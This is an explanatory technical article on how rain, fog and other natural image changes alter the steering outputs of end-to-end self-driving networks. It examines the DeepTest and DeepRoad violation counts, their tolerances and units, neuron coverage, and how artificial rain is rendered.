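# How rain and other natural image changes alter the steering of end-to-end self-driving systems

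## Background: end-to-end steering and natural changes to the image

An end-to-end driving system is a neural network that turns sensor input, mainly camera images, directly into steering or a planned path. Older designs use one program to find the lane markings, another to plan a course between them, and a controller to turn the wheel. Engineers train an end-to-end system on recordings of people driving until its output resembles what the drivers did, without writing any of those intermediate steps themselves.

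Training does not specify which parts of the image matter. If dry asphalt and crisp lane paint accompany every left-hand bend in the recordings, the network may come to depend on the dryness as well as the bend. Rain, fog, glare or dirt on the lens then changes the image, and can change the steering even though the road's shape is the same. Researchers have studied this effect since at least 2017, first by adding artificial rain to recorded road images and later in simulators and real cars.

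### From a camera frame to one steering number

End-to-end steering is older than modern deep learning. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) described a three-layer network that took in camera and laser range-finder data and put out a direction of travel. Later work usually copies DAVE-2, a design from the chip maker NVIDIA. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) gives its full structure, which has nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable weights, a tiny number by current standards.

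The network receives each frame from a camera behind the windscreen as a grid of pixels with one brightness channel and two colour channels. The first layer rescales the pixel values by a fixed rule. Five convolutional layers follow. Each slides small filters (grids of weights, here 5 by 5 or 3 by 3) across its input. At each position, the layer multiplies the values under a filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products, so the result is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. Early filters typically respond to edges. Later filters work on the outputs of earlier layers and can respond to larger arrangements, such as the border of a road. Three fully connected layers then combine the convolutional outputs into one number.

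DAVE-2 represents steering as 1/*r*, where *r* is the turning radius in metres. A bend with a radius of 50 metres gives 0.02 to the right or −0.02 to the left, and driving straight gives zero. Bojarski and colleagues chose 1/*r* over an angle because it does not depend on the car's geometry, and over *r* because *r* is infinite on a straight road.

Training is imitation. For each recorded frame $x_i$ there is a steering command $y_i$ from the human driver, and training looks for weights $w$ that make the mean squared error (MSE) small:

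$$\mathrm{MSE}(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f_w(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2$$

Here $f_w(x_i)$ is the network's output for the frame. Because the errors are squared, one error of 0.3 adds as much to the total as nine errors of 0.1. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error and shifts the weight slightly to reduce that error. The network learns only from the human steering, and nobody marks where the road is. Even so, when Bojarski and colleagues looked at the first two convolutional layers, the outline of an unpaved road stood out clearly, while a picture of a forest with no road produced mostly noise.

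A network trained only to copy competent drivers will slowly drift off the road, because those drivers rarely stray from their lane and their recordings contain few examples of returning to it. The NVIDIA team therefore added images from cameras mounted to the left and right, plus artificially shifted and rotated views, and paired each with the steering that would bring the car back to the correct position within two seconds.

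By March 2016, Bojarski and colleagues had collected about 72 hours of driving data, mostly from New Jersey, by day and night and in clear, cloudy, foggy, snowy and rainy weather. On a typical local drive, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. They write that the system works in sunny, cloudy and rainy conditions, but give no separate figure for rain.

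Later papers usually use "DAVE-2" to mean the network's architecture, retrained on data other than NVIDIA's. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, for example, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) trained a network of this type on 292,000 image-command pairs from 150 runs along one 450-metre street. NVIDIA's hours of driving in rain are no evidence of how such a retrained network will behave in rain.

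### The Udacity models and the trouble with their units

Most of the early rain tests used entries to a competition run by Udacity, an online education company. Udacity published road video with the matching steering and asked teams to predict the steering from the images. The 101,397 training frames cover little driving time because three cameras recorded at once, each at about 20 frames per second. Valiente, Zaman and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles*, count five trips totaling 1,694 seconds, a little over 28 minutes, in sunny and overcast weather. Du, Guo and Simpson (2019), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, list the five trips and mention direct sun, hard shadows and a summit, but no rain.

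Du and colleagues are almost certainly wrong to attribute these recordings to NVIDIA's DAVE-2 project, as are Oinar and Kim (2022) in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction*. Oinar and Kim themselves place the drives in California, on El Camino and around the block at Udacity's office, whereas NVIDIA drove mainly in New Jersey. Models trained on NVIDIA's recordings might have seen rain in training, but rain is new to a model trained on the Udacity data.

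Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built a testing tool called DeepTest and used it on Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, the entries that finished second, third and sixth. *DeepRoad* (2018), a follow-up that simulates bad weather in a different way, covers Chauffeur again and adds Autumn and Rwightman.

| Entry | What goes in | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Rambo | Differences between three consecutive frames | Three convolutional networks, merged at the last layer |
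| Chauffeur | Features from the previous 100 frames | A convolutional network, then a recurrent one that carries information forward in time |
| Epoch | One frame | One convolutional network |
| Autumn | Optical flow, the apparent motion between frames | One convolutional network |
| Rwightman | Not public | Not public |

A raindrop that sits still on the lens adds roughly the same pattern to every frame, so much of it should cancel when Rambo's preprocessing subtracts one frame from the next. Falling streaks move between frames, so they do not cancel. Epoch doesn't use earlier frames, so it cannot remove either kind of rain this way.

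Udacity ranked the entries by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the MSE. Oinar and Kim report an RMSE of 0.051 for the winner, Komanda, and 0.056 for Rambo on the final test set. Their own DAVE-2-style network, trained on the same data, reached 0.133. Du and colleagues trained a network that scored 0.19 on their validation images and judged it hardly better than always predicting straight ahead. The useful range is therefore about 0.05 to 0.2. Tian and colleagues list 0.06 as Rambo's "reported MSE", but this appears to be an RMSE, since an RMSE of 0.056 corresponds to an MSE of about 0.003.

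Papers differ in what they mean by "steering angle" and in the units they use. The term can refer to the angle of the road wheels or that of the steering wheel, which turns much further. *Imitation Learning for Vision-based Lane Keeping Assistance* (2017) points out that the conversion between the two differs from car to car. Tian and colleagues describe the Udacity values as road-wheel angles of up to 25 degrees either way, divided by 25 to fall between −1 and 1. Valiente and colleagues describe the same data as steering-wheel angles in radians.

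The effect of a steering error of 0.1 depends on the unit. According to Tian and colleagues, it equals 2.5 degrees at the road wheels, which would make a car with 2.8 metres between its axles follow a circle with a radius of about 64 metres. If the unit is instead radians at the steering wheel, the error is 5.7 degrees there. With a typical steering ratio of 15 to 1, that is 0.4 degrees at the road wheels, giving a radius of about 420 metres. If the error lasted for ten metres of travel, the car would end up nearly 80 centimetres off course in the first case and 12 centimetres in the second.

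The recorded angles are probably those of the steering wheel. Valiente and colleagues plot the distribution of angles and note that they show only those between −1 and 1 radian. This implies that larger values exist, and a fraction of the maximum cannot exceed 1. *DeepRoad* counts disagreements of more than 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, which would be odd thresholds for road wheels that stop at 25. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) nevertheless uses the 25-degree scaling, equating an average error of 0.1 with 2.5 degrees. Lambertenghi and colleagues, working with their own car, treat 3.14 as half a turn of the steering wheel, so their unit is apparently radians. Raw steering errors from different papers are not comparable without checking the units.

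### Newer systems

In most current end-to-end research, the network outputs a planned path rather than a single number. The path is a series of positions for the car over the next few seconds, and a separate controller converts it into steering and speed. Some systems also contain a language model, which can take instructions or produce a written explanation along with the path. Error is usually measured as the distance in metres between planned and recorded positions. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists two such measures, average and final displacement error. In these systems, an error caused by rain first appears as a bent or shortened path.

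Tesla and the British company Wayve also use the term "end-to-end" for their driving software. Tesla's release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which customers received in early 2024, described the part for city streets as a single end-to-end neural network. Developers apply the term to large networks with several learned stages, so the label alone does not mean that a product resembles DAVE-2 or shares its weaknesses.

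### Natural changes, adversarial changes and the several effects of rain

A natural transformation is a change to an image that imitates something ordinary, such as rain, fog or glare, and is not chosen to fool the network. If $T$ is the transformation, $f$ the network and $x$ the original frame, the steering deviation is $f(T(x)) - f(x)$, the output for the altered frame minus the output for the original. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is found by searching for the small change $\delta$ that makes $|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|$ as large as possible, often under a limit that keeps $\delta$ invisible to people. A network that fails on such a pattern can still be safe in practice if the pattern never occurs on a road, but failures in rain matter because rain is common.

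The distinction between the two is not always sharp. A tester who tries a thousand kinds of rain and reports only the worst has also carried out a search, even though each image looks natural. The result shows that a bad case exists but gives little information about how often a driver would encounter one.

Testers need a rule for what the output should have been before they can call a deviation an error. Tian and colleagues use a metamorphic relation, which is a rule that links a program's outputs on two related inputs. Their rule is that the steering for a given scene should not change much with the weather or the light, so testers don't have to work out the correct angle for every altered image. *DeepRoad* first states the rule as strict equality and then relaxes it to an error bound, because small differences do no harm. The rule is reasonable for steering but would be a poor one for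 speed, since a sensible driver slows down in heavy rain.

Rain has several visual effects, which can occur separately. Falling drops appear as fine moving streaks and reduce contrast. Drops on the lens or windscreen bend light, which blurs or displaces the image of whatever is behind them, and they can remain after the rain stops. A wet road is darker, reflects headlights and sky, and can hide the lane paint. An artificial rain filter may reproduce only one of these effects. Lambertenghi and colleagues partly separate them. They list rain and raindrops separately among their synthetic changes, and they treat raindrops and wet road surfaces as separate conditions in their real-weather drives.

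Water also reduces tyre grip, which affects the car's path independently of the camera image. On a slippery bend, a car can run wide even when the network gives the right steering command. Tests on recorded images do not include this effect. On a real wet road, water affects both the image and the grip, so a car leaving its lane does not by itself prove that the network misread the image.

### Open loop, closed loop and distribution shift

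In an open-loop test, the network processes recorded images, and its output does not affect the next image. Even if the network outputs a hard left turn, the next frame still shows the view from where the human driver kept the car. In a closed-loop test, the network steers the car, so if it steers slightly left, the next image shows the view from slightly further left. Closed-loop tests can measure the cross-track error, which is the sideways distance between the path driven and the reference path.

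Two networks with the same MSE in an open-loop test can drive very differently. Suppose one network errs by 0.1 to the left on every frame, and another alternates between errors of 0.1 to the left and 0.1 to the right. Both have an MSE of 0.01, but if neither corrects itself, the first car leaves the road within seconds, while the second wobbles and stays roughly on course.

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared open-loop and closed-loop tests of steering networks, which they call "offline" and "online" tests. Large open-loop errors always led to severe safety violations in closed-loop driving, but the open-loop tests missed many of the violations that appeared in closed-loop driving. A good open-loop result is therefore only weak evidence that a network will steer safely.

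Work on newer systems also finds a gap between open-loop and closed-loop scores. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that open-loop tests score a system on situations the human expert encountered, while closed-loop tests score it on situations it got itself into. It adds that closed-loop scores are imperfect too, because they depend on the controller and the simulator. Open-loop scores still have some value. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that researchers at Waymo found that, within one family of networks, open-loop error and closed-loop failures follow a regular curve as data and computing power grow. The relationship does not hold across different designs.

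An early simulator from NVIDIA used recorded video of real driving to test a steering network in closed loop. It moved a virtual car according to the network's command and warped the next frame to approximate the view from the new position. Whenever the car was more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator reset it and counted a human intervention.

Much of this comes from distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a network was trained on and those it receives in use. For example, a network might learn from 28 minutes of dry driving in California and then have to steer through a downpour. A car's own mistakes can also cause distribution shift, since recordings of good driving rarely include views from the edge of the lane. In a closed loop, rain can cause both kinds of shift, because the altered image leads to steering errors that take the car to a position from which the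 network has little practice in recovering. An open-loop rain test captures only the shift caused by the altered image.

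## Experiments on recorded road images with rain added

Adding artificial rain to a recorded drive is the easiest way to test whether rain changes a network's steering. The road, the traffic and the car's position are the same in both versions, so any difference in the output comes from the added rain. Footage of real rain does not allow this comparison, because nobody can film the same moment both wet and dry.

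A tester still has to decide which differences count as errors. Software testers call a source of correct answers a test oracle. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018) point out in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* that learned programs are harder to check than conventional ones because they infer their rules from training data and have no complete specification. A recorded drive provides the steering angle the human driver chose, but that is only one of many acceptable answers, since another driver might take the same bend a little wider and be just as safe.

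A metamorphic relation avoids part of this problem. *DeepRoad* uses the sine function as an example. Someone who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still find many faults in a program that computes it by comparing its results for 0.7 and −0.7, because sin(−*x*) must equal −sin(*x*). Sine obeys this relation exactly, but the steering rule has to tolerate small changes when rain is added, so the results of a rain test depend heavily on how much difference the tester allows.

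### Two ways to count an error

For DeepTest, Tian and colleagues set the limit with this rule:

$$\bigl(y_i - f(T(x_i))\bigr)^2 \le \lambda \cdot \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$$

where $y_i$ is the human driver's angle for frame $i$, $f(T(x_i))$ is the network's output for the altered frame, and $\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered frames. The tester chooses λ. A small value produces false alarms, and a large one lets real errors through. A frame that breaks the inequality is a violation.

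*DeepRoad* leaves the human driver out of the comparison. It counts the frames on which the network's own output moves by more than a bound ε:

$$N(\varepsilon)=\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\,|f(x_i)-f(T(x_i))|>\varepsilon\,\bigr]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the steering deviation exceeds ε and 0 otherwise.

These rules can disagree about the same frame. Suppose the driver went straight, so the label is 0, and DeepTest allows an error of 0.13. If the network outputs 0.15 both with and without rain, DeepTest records a violation and DeepRoad records no inconsistency. If rain changes the output from −0.10 to 0.10, DeepTest records no violation, but DeepRoad measures a deviation of 0.20.

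DeepTest's totals can therefore include frames that the network already got wrong in dry weather. If a network's errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% of its unaltered frames would break the rule at λ = 1, and about 2.5% at λ = 5. The paper's tables don't list violations for unaltered frames, so readers can't subtract them from the rain counts.

DeepTest also allows larger errors from networks that are less accurate on unaltered images. Tian and colleagues measured errors of 0.05 for Rambo, 0.06 for Chauffeur and 0.10 for Epoch on those images, so Epoch can miss by more than Rambo on the same rainy frame before DeepTest counts a violation.

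### How large an error DeepTest allows

Tian and colleagues label those three figures as mean squared errors. If that label is correct, Chauffeur's 0.06 with λ = 5 allows a squared error of 0.30, or an error of about 0.55 (√0.30). The paper scales steering angles so that 1 stands for 25 degrees at the road wheels. A car could therefore steer 13.7 degrees off course, more than half of full lock, and turn sharply off a straight road without breaking the rule.

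The errors labelled MSE are actually root mean squared errors, like Udacity's own scores. The team's released code, ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest*, takes a square root at the end of the calculation but prints the result as "mse". Chauffeur's true MSE is therefore about 0.06², or 0.0036. With λ = 5, the allowed error is √(5 × 0.0036), or about 0.13, which is 3.4 degrees on the paper's scaling.

The same code reads the labels for one of the test recordings from a field called "steering_wheel_angle" and saves them without dividing by 25. This supports the view that the numbers are radians at the steering wheel, not fractions of 25 degrees at the road wheels. The table converts each reading into a distance, assuming as before a steering ratio of 15 to 1 and 2.8 metres between the axles.

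| Meaning of 0.06 | Unit of the labels | Allowed error at the road wheels | Sideways drift over 10 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | Fraction of 25 degrees | 13.7 degrees | 4.1 metres |
| RMSE | Fraction of 25 degrees | 3.4 degrees | 1.0 metre |
| MSE | Radians at the steering wheel | 2.1 degrees | 65 centimetres |
| RMSE | Radians at the steering wheel | 0.5 degrees | 16 centimetres |

The bottom row is right if the team put the true MSE into their formula, as the formula requires, but they may have put in 0.06, believing it to be the MSE. The paper contains weak evidence that they did. The altered images that broke the rule had an MSE of 0.41, against 0.035 for their originals. An MSE of 0.41 corresponds to a typical error of 0.64, just above a tolerance of 0.55 but nearly five times a tolerance of 0.13. However, the average seems to include strongly rotated images that the team later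 excluded, and 0.41 might be another root MSE mislabelled as an MSE. Assuming the likelier unit, a DeepTest violation at λ = 5 means an error that would carry the car at least 16 centimetres off course in ten metres, and possibly at least 65.

### What the DeepTest team did

Tian and colleagues chose Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch partly because all three ran on Keras, the software library their tool supported. Trained versions of Rambo and Chauffeur were available. For Epoch they had only the instructions, so they trained it themselves on Udacity's data.

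They then altered images from Udacity's test recordings in nine ways. Changing the brightness adds a constant to every pixel, and changing the contrast multiplies every pixel by a constant. Translation, scaling, shearing and rotation move the pixels around, as if the camera had shifted or tilted. Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours. They created the rain and fog by combining Adobe Photoshop filters, which may not closely match real weather.

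The metamorphic relation may not hold when a change moves the pixels. If an image rotates by 30 degrees, the road in it points in a different direction, and the original steering may no longer be right. For the seven simple changes, Tian and colleagues therefore counted violations only at settings where the network's MSE on the altered images stayed within a margin of its MSE on the originals. They did not apply this filter to rain and fog, because these should leave the correct steering unchanged.

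This filter can leave the worst failures out of the counts for simple changes. If a slight blur ruined a network's steering on nearly every frame, the MSE would rise sharply and the filter would discard the blur as an unfair test. The counts for rain and fog include such failures, so DeepTest's 741 violations in rain and 144 for brightness are not a fair measure of which change does more harm.

The team also built a search that combines simple image changes, guided by how many of the network's neurons the resulting image activates. Rain and fog were not among the available changes, so the rain images did not come from a search for bad cases. This makes them better evidence of ordinary sensitivity than the images from the search.

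### Violations in rain and fog

At λ = 5, DeepTest recorded 6,339 violations across the three networks. The table lists the violations for each network and, in brackets, how many the team later judged to be false alarms.

| Change to the image | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 650 (12) | 64 (0) | 27 (11) | 741 (23) |
| Fog | 201 (6) | 135 (0) | 4,112 (28) | 4,448 (34) |
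| Guided search | 89 (3) | 65 (0) | 666 (43) | 820 (46) |
| Simple changes | 152 (5) | 129 (14) | 49 (8) | 330 (27) |

At one point the paper's text gives 4,448 for rain and 741 for fog. The figure for rain should be 741, because the breakdown by network that the text itself quotes for rain adds up to that number. The error makes the effect of rain look six times as large.

The total of 6,339 also comes mostly from one combination, Rambo in fog, which accounts for 65% of it. Rambo had the fewest violations in rain and by far the most in fog, so it makes little sense to call it robust or fragile to bad weather in general.

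How each network prepares its images may explain part of this pattern. ARiSE-Lab's code for Rambo rescales the differences between frames by a fixed factor. Fog that halves the contrast also halves these differences, and the fixed factor does not restore them. Chauffeur's code spreads out the brightness values in each image before the network receives it, which would restore some of the lost contrast. If the rain filter laid the same streaks over every frame, Rambo's subtraction of one frame from another would remove most of them. Tian and colleagues report only the counts and did not test these explanations.

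The choice of λ affects the rain result far more than the fog result. Rain produced 6,133 violations at λ = 1 but only 63 at λ = 10. The permitted error grows with the square root of λ, so raising λ from 5 to 10 widens it by 41%. This removes 91% of the remaining rain violations but only 37% of the fog violations, leaving 2,801 in fog. Most of the rain violations at λ = 5 were therefore close to the limit, while many of the fog violations were well beyond it.

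Before any retraining, Epoch's average error rose from 0.10 on unaltered images to 0.13 with rain and 0.18 with fog. The small increase with rain is consistent with the rain filter pushing Epoch's steering past the limit on relatively few frames.

### How reliable the false-alarm check is

Tian and colleagues inspected the reported violations themselves and judged 23 of the 741 rain cases, or 3%, to be false alarms in which the steering was in fact safe. The rate was under 2% for Chauffeur (12 of 650) but 41% for Rambo (11 of 27). Without the false alarms, Rambo has 16 violations in rain, too few to say much about when they happen.

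All the authors reviewed the images and agreed on the false alarms, though they call the inspection subjective and approximate. People are good at noticing when an arrow drawn on a road scene points at the kerb, but they would struggle to judge an error of half a degree at the road wheels, which is what the rule permits at its strictest. Some of the violations left after the inspection may therefore be ones that nobody could confidently call dangerous.

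The inspection also covered only frames that DeepTest had already flagged, so it gives no estimate of how many harmful rain errors stayed within the tolerance. At λ = 5, the rule could miss a network that consistently steers too far left by slightly less than the permitted amount.

### DeepRoad's counts and the case of Autumn

*DeepTest* simulates rain mostly by drawing lines over the image. *DeepRoad* argues that a wet camera or windscreen would also blur the view, so a tester can't tell whether a violation reveals a weakness in the network or in the test. *DeepRoad* instead uses a generative network, trained on Udacity images and frames from online video, to redraw sunny scenes as rainy or snowy ones. It then counts inconsistencies in the steering of three Udacity networks, using four different bounds on how much the steering angle may change.

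| Scene and network | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain, Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain, Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |
| Snow, Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow, Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow, Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |

If these angles are measured at the steering wheel, as seems likely, a deviation of 10 degrees moves the car about 20 centimetres sideways over ten metres, and a deviation of 40 degrees moves it about 80 centimetres. Chauffeur and Rwightman look almost equally sensitive to rain at the lowest bound. At the highest, Chauffeur still has 71 inconsistencies and Rwightman has none, so the two differ in how often they make large errors.

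The counts are hard to convert into rates because the sunny originals came from two highway recordings, one of 15,212 frames and one of 5,614, and *DeepRoad* does not state which recording each count comes from. Chauffeur's 710 inconsistencies would be 12.6% of the shorter recording, 4.7% of the longer one, or 3.4% of both together. For Autumn in rain, the possible rates are 94%, 35% and 25%. At least some of the snow results must come from the longer recording, because Autumn's 11,635 inconsistencies are more than the number of frames in the shorter one.

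Autumn's rain results are also odd because the number of deviations is the same at every threshold from 10 to 40 degrees. On each frame, rain changed the steering either by no more than 10 degrees or by more than 40. When an image gradually becomes harder to read, one would expect many small errors and fewer large ones, as with Chauffeur and Rwightman. Autumn's result looks more like an output that jumps to an extreme value and stays there. A fault in how the testers fed images to the network could produce the same pattern. A copying error in the table could too, but this is less likely because the snow results show a similar pattern. The snow counts vary between thresholds, but 88% of the deviations over 10 degrees are also over 40.

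*DeepRoad* suggests that Autumn does badly because it uses a purely convolutional network and does not draw on earlier frames. But Autumn does use a little history, because its input is optical flow. Its failure may have more to do with generated video than with rain. The generator redraws each frame separately, and if the texture of the wet road varies slightly between frames, the optical flow will contain motion that never took place. Autumn would be more vulnerable to this flicker than a network that receives ordinary images.

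DeepTest's results don't support the idea that memory makes a network less sensitive to rain either. Chauffeur, which uses the previous 100 frames, had ten times as many rain violations as Epoch, which uses one, though Epoch's looser tolerance may account for some of the gap.

The published paper also acknowledges that the researchers had no good measure of image realism and that the generator can drop objects such as trees or cars. If a car disappears, the image no longer shows the same scene in different weather, which undermines the metamorphic relation. The researchers also describe Udacity's dataset as small and the networks as simple, and they expect a stronger network trained on more data to show far fewer inconsistencies.

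### Rain combined with night

In a later experiment, reported in *SMET*, Ao and Pan (2021) trained three steering networks on Udacity's data and tested each on 1,000 pairs of images. Because the number of pairs is known, violations can be expressed as a rate. They counted a violation when a network's steering outputs for the two images differed by more than 5 degrees, half the lowest threshold used in *DeepRoad*. If the unit is degrees at the steering wheel, a 5-degree difference would make the car drift only about 10 centimetres over ten metres.

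Ao and Pan found that changing day to night produced violations in 13.5% of pairs for Autumn, 16.8% for Rwightman and 17.3% for a DAVE-style network. (The network called Rwightman in the results is called Rambo in the text, so its identity is uncertain.) When they also added rain, the rates roughly tripled, to 45.5%, 47.1% and 46.9%. They did not test rain in daylight, so the figures don't show how much of the increase rain would cause by itself.

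Autumn had the lowest rate of the three systems here, although its result in *DeepRoad* was extreme. The training, images and bound all differed between the two experiments, so this result doesn't overturn the *DeepRoad* count. It does suggest that something particular to the *DeepRoad* set-up contributed to that count, not Autumn's design alone.

Ao and Pan take the higher rate as evidence that combined changes are better at finding faults. They may be right, but applying two artificial changes also makes an image less like anything a camera would record, and damage to the image could cause some of the extra violations. They warn that a violation is only a sign of potentially wrong behaviour and may turn out to be merely "suspicious". This warning applies especially to a dark, wet road, where a careful driver might not do exactly what the daytime driver did.

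### Does neuron coverage help to find these errors?

Testers cannot try every kind of rain on every road, so they would like a measure of when they have tested enough. For conventional software they often use code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. A fault in a line that never runs will go unnoticed. Tian and colleagues adapted a similar idea for networks, called neuron coverage:

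$$\text{neuron coverage}=\frac{\text{number of neurons activated by at least one test image}}{\text{total number of neurons}}$$

A neuron counts as activated when its output, scaled relative to the other outputs in its layer, exceeds a chosen threshold. For a convolutional filter, which produces a grid of values, the output is the average of the grid. The paper gives a threshold of 0.2 for all experiments, but ARiSE-Lab's code for Chauffeur uses 0.1 for the convolutional part and 0.4 for the recurrent part.

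DeepTest uses a guided search to raise this number. The search takes an image, randomly picks two of the seven simple changes and their strengths, and checks whether the result activates any new neurons. If it does, the search keeps the new image, records which changes worked and continues from it. After a set number of failures, it goes back to an earlier image.

The guided search works well if measured only by neuron coverage. In Chauffeur's convolutional part, 100 ordinary road images activated 46% of the neurons, and 7,000 altered versions made without guidance raised this to 75%. The guided search reached 88% with 254 images. For Epoch, the ordinary images activated 25%, the unguided versions 41%, and the guided search 51% with 221 images.

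Higher coverage is useful only if it leads testers to more errors, and the evidence for that is thin. Tian and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between coverage and steering angle, a measure that runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when neither quantity tends to rise or fall with the other. It was 0.78 for Epoch but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. All three results were statistically significant, but with thousands of images even a tiny effect can easily be significant. A correlation of −0.10 accounts for about 1% of the variation in the ranks. Tian and colleagues nevertheless conclude that coverage follows the variety of a network's inputs and outputs closely enough to guide testing.

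Epoch's coverage correlates strongly with its steering angle, which means that more neurons tend to be active when it steers to one side than to the other. Even this strong correlation does not show whether the steering is wrong. To justify the search, one would want to know whether images that raise coverage cause more errors than an equal number of random combinations of the same changes. The paper compares guided and unguided images by coverage but not by errors.

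The search produced 820 violations at λ = 5, a rate of 61% if they came from the 1,339 images it generated for the three networks. But the search can shift, shear and rotate an image repeatedly, and Tian and colleagues did not apply their filter to the results. In some of these images the road may have pointed in a new direction, so that the original steering was no longer correct.

The largest of Rambo's three sub-networks reached 97% coverage on the 100 unaltered images, so the search could raise it very little. A tester who relied on coverage could have stopped there, before trying any rain or fog, and missed Rambo's 4,112 fog violations. In Chauffeur's recurrent part, which produces the final steering output, different simple changes activated almost exactly the same neurons, with a median difference of 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Coverage of that part therefore hardly distinguishes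 one kind of altered image from another.

Four years after DeepTest appeared, Toohey, Raunak and Binkley (2021) still described the usefulness of neuron coverage for exposing failures as a hypothesis. In *From Neuron Coverage to Steering Angle*, they made realistic changes to road images and examined the effect on both coverage and the network's output, which is more useful to a tester than measuring coverage alone.

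None of this affects the rain counts in DeepTest or DeepRoad, because neither team used coverage to choose its rainy images. But it means that high coverage does not guarantee that a steering network can cope with rain.

### From altered frames to driving

These tests are useful for showing that a network is sensitive to a change in the image. They can also compare networks on identical scenes if the tolerance is the same for each. *DeepRoad*'s fixed bound in degrees suits such comparisons better than *DeepTest*'s rule, which adjusts the tolerance to each network's ordinary error.

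The danger to a car is harder to infer, partly because violations on neighbouring frames are not separate events. At 20 frames per second, Chauffeur's 650 rain violations could come from as little as 33 seconds of driving on a few difficult stretches. Chauffeur is especially likely to produce runs of consecutive violations because each output depends on about five seconds of earlier frames.

The counts do not distinguish isolated errors from consecutive ones, which can take the car much further off course. At 20 metres per second, a car travels one metre between frames. An error of 3.4 degrees at the road wheels on a single frame would move it about one centimetre sideways and turn it by roughly one degree, and steering over the next few frames could correct this. The same error in the same direction for ten consecutive frames, or half a second, would take the car about a metre off course.

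The counts also don't measure how often a driver would meet such a frame. Estimating that would require knowing how common each intensity of rain is on the roads in question and testing the network on rain in those proportions. Tian and colleagues and the *DeepRoad* team each picked a style of rain and applied it to the roads Udacity had recorded. The *DeepRoad* team deliberately chose heavy rain, which most wet journeys don't involve.

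Codevilla (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that errors measured on images from side-mounted cameras predicted driving performance better than errors from the forward-facing camera alone, which partly closes the gap between open-loop scores and actual driving. A side camera gives roughly the view from a car that has drifted in its lane. Udacity recorded such views, but ARiSE-Lab's code takes its test images from the centre camera. Adding rain to the side images as well would be an easy way to check whether a network can still steer back to the lane centre after rain has pushed it off course.

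## How artificial rain is made, and how closely it matches real rain

The violation counts from DeepTest and DeepRoad are evidence about rain only to the extent that the altered images resemble what a camera records on a wet day. Testers can make these images in several ways, from applying a Photoshop filter to reconstructing the street in 3D, but every method omits some effects of real rain.

### Drawn streaks

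The simplest method scatters bright dots over an empty layer, smears them in one direction into streaks, and lays the result over the photograph. DeepTest acknowledges that its Photoshop rain might not be exactly reproducible in reality, because of factors such as the sun's position and the angle and size of the drops.

A simple streak filter has no information about distance, so it draws the same streaks over a kerb two metres away and a building two hundred metres away. It also leaves the asphalt dry and the lane paint sharp. These gaps strengthen the objection in *DeepRoad* that such images lack the blur of a wet lens. A network that steers badly on them may only be reacting to thin white lines that would not appear on a real rainy drive.

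Recordings from real cars support the objection. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, selected 6,028 rainy frames from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. The frames showed gloomy scenes and out-of-focus drops on the lens, but no visible falling rain, which is the effect a streak filter adds.

### Haze, and how little of it ordinary rain produces

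Physics-based methods start from distance. Fog and distant rain scatter light away from the path between an object and the camera, and scatter daylight into it. The standard haze formula covers both effects:

$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,\bigl(1-e^{-\beta d}\bigr)$$

Here $I$ is the observed colour, $J$ the colour of the object without haze, $A$ the airlight (the colour of the haze itself) and $d$ the distance. The coefficient β sets how quickly the view fades.

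For example, a fog might have β = 0.02 per metre and an airlight of 220, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. In clear air, the asphalt has a brightness of 50 and the lane paint 200, a difference of 150.

| Distance | Share of the object's light that arrives | Asphalt | Lane paint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 82% | 81 | 204 | 123 |
| 100 metres | 14% | 197 | 217 | 20 |

In real fog, lane markings just ahead of the car stay easy to see, while those 100 metres away almost vanish. A fog filter that fades every pixel equally does not reproduce this, because it reduces contrast as much in the nearest markings as at the horizon.

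Rain fades the view much less than fog does. Tremblay and colleagues replace $e^{-\beta d}$ with $e^{-0.312R^{0.67}d}$, where $R$ is the rainfall in millimetres per hour. They don't give the unit of the distance $d$, but it must be kilometres, since in metres a rainfall of 5 mm/h would hide nearly everything beyond a few metres. At 5 mm/h, an object 100 metres away keeps 91% of its contrast. At 50 mm/h, a violent downpour, it keeps 65%. An image that hides the road in grey is therefore closer to fog than to rain.

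Their renderer then adds individual drops. A particle simulator calculates the path of every drop wider than a millimetre. For each visible drop, the software picks a matching streak from a library and stretches it to fit the path. The library holds 20 streaks, each with ten versions for the way a falling drop wobbles. The software calculates the colour separately, because a drop works like a lens with a field of view of 165 degrees and gathers light from much of the sky and street, not only from what is directly behind it. Finally, the software blurs streaks that are out of focus and blends them into the hazy image.

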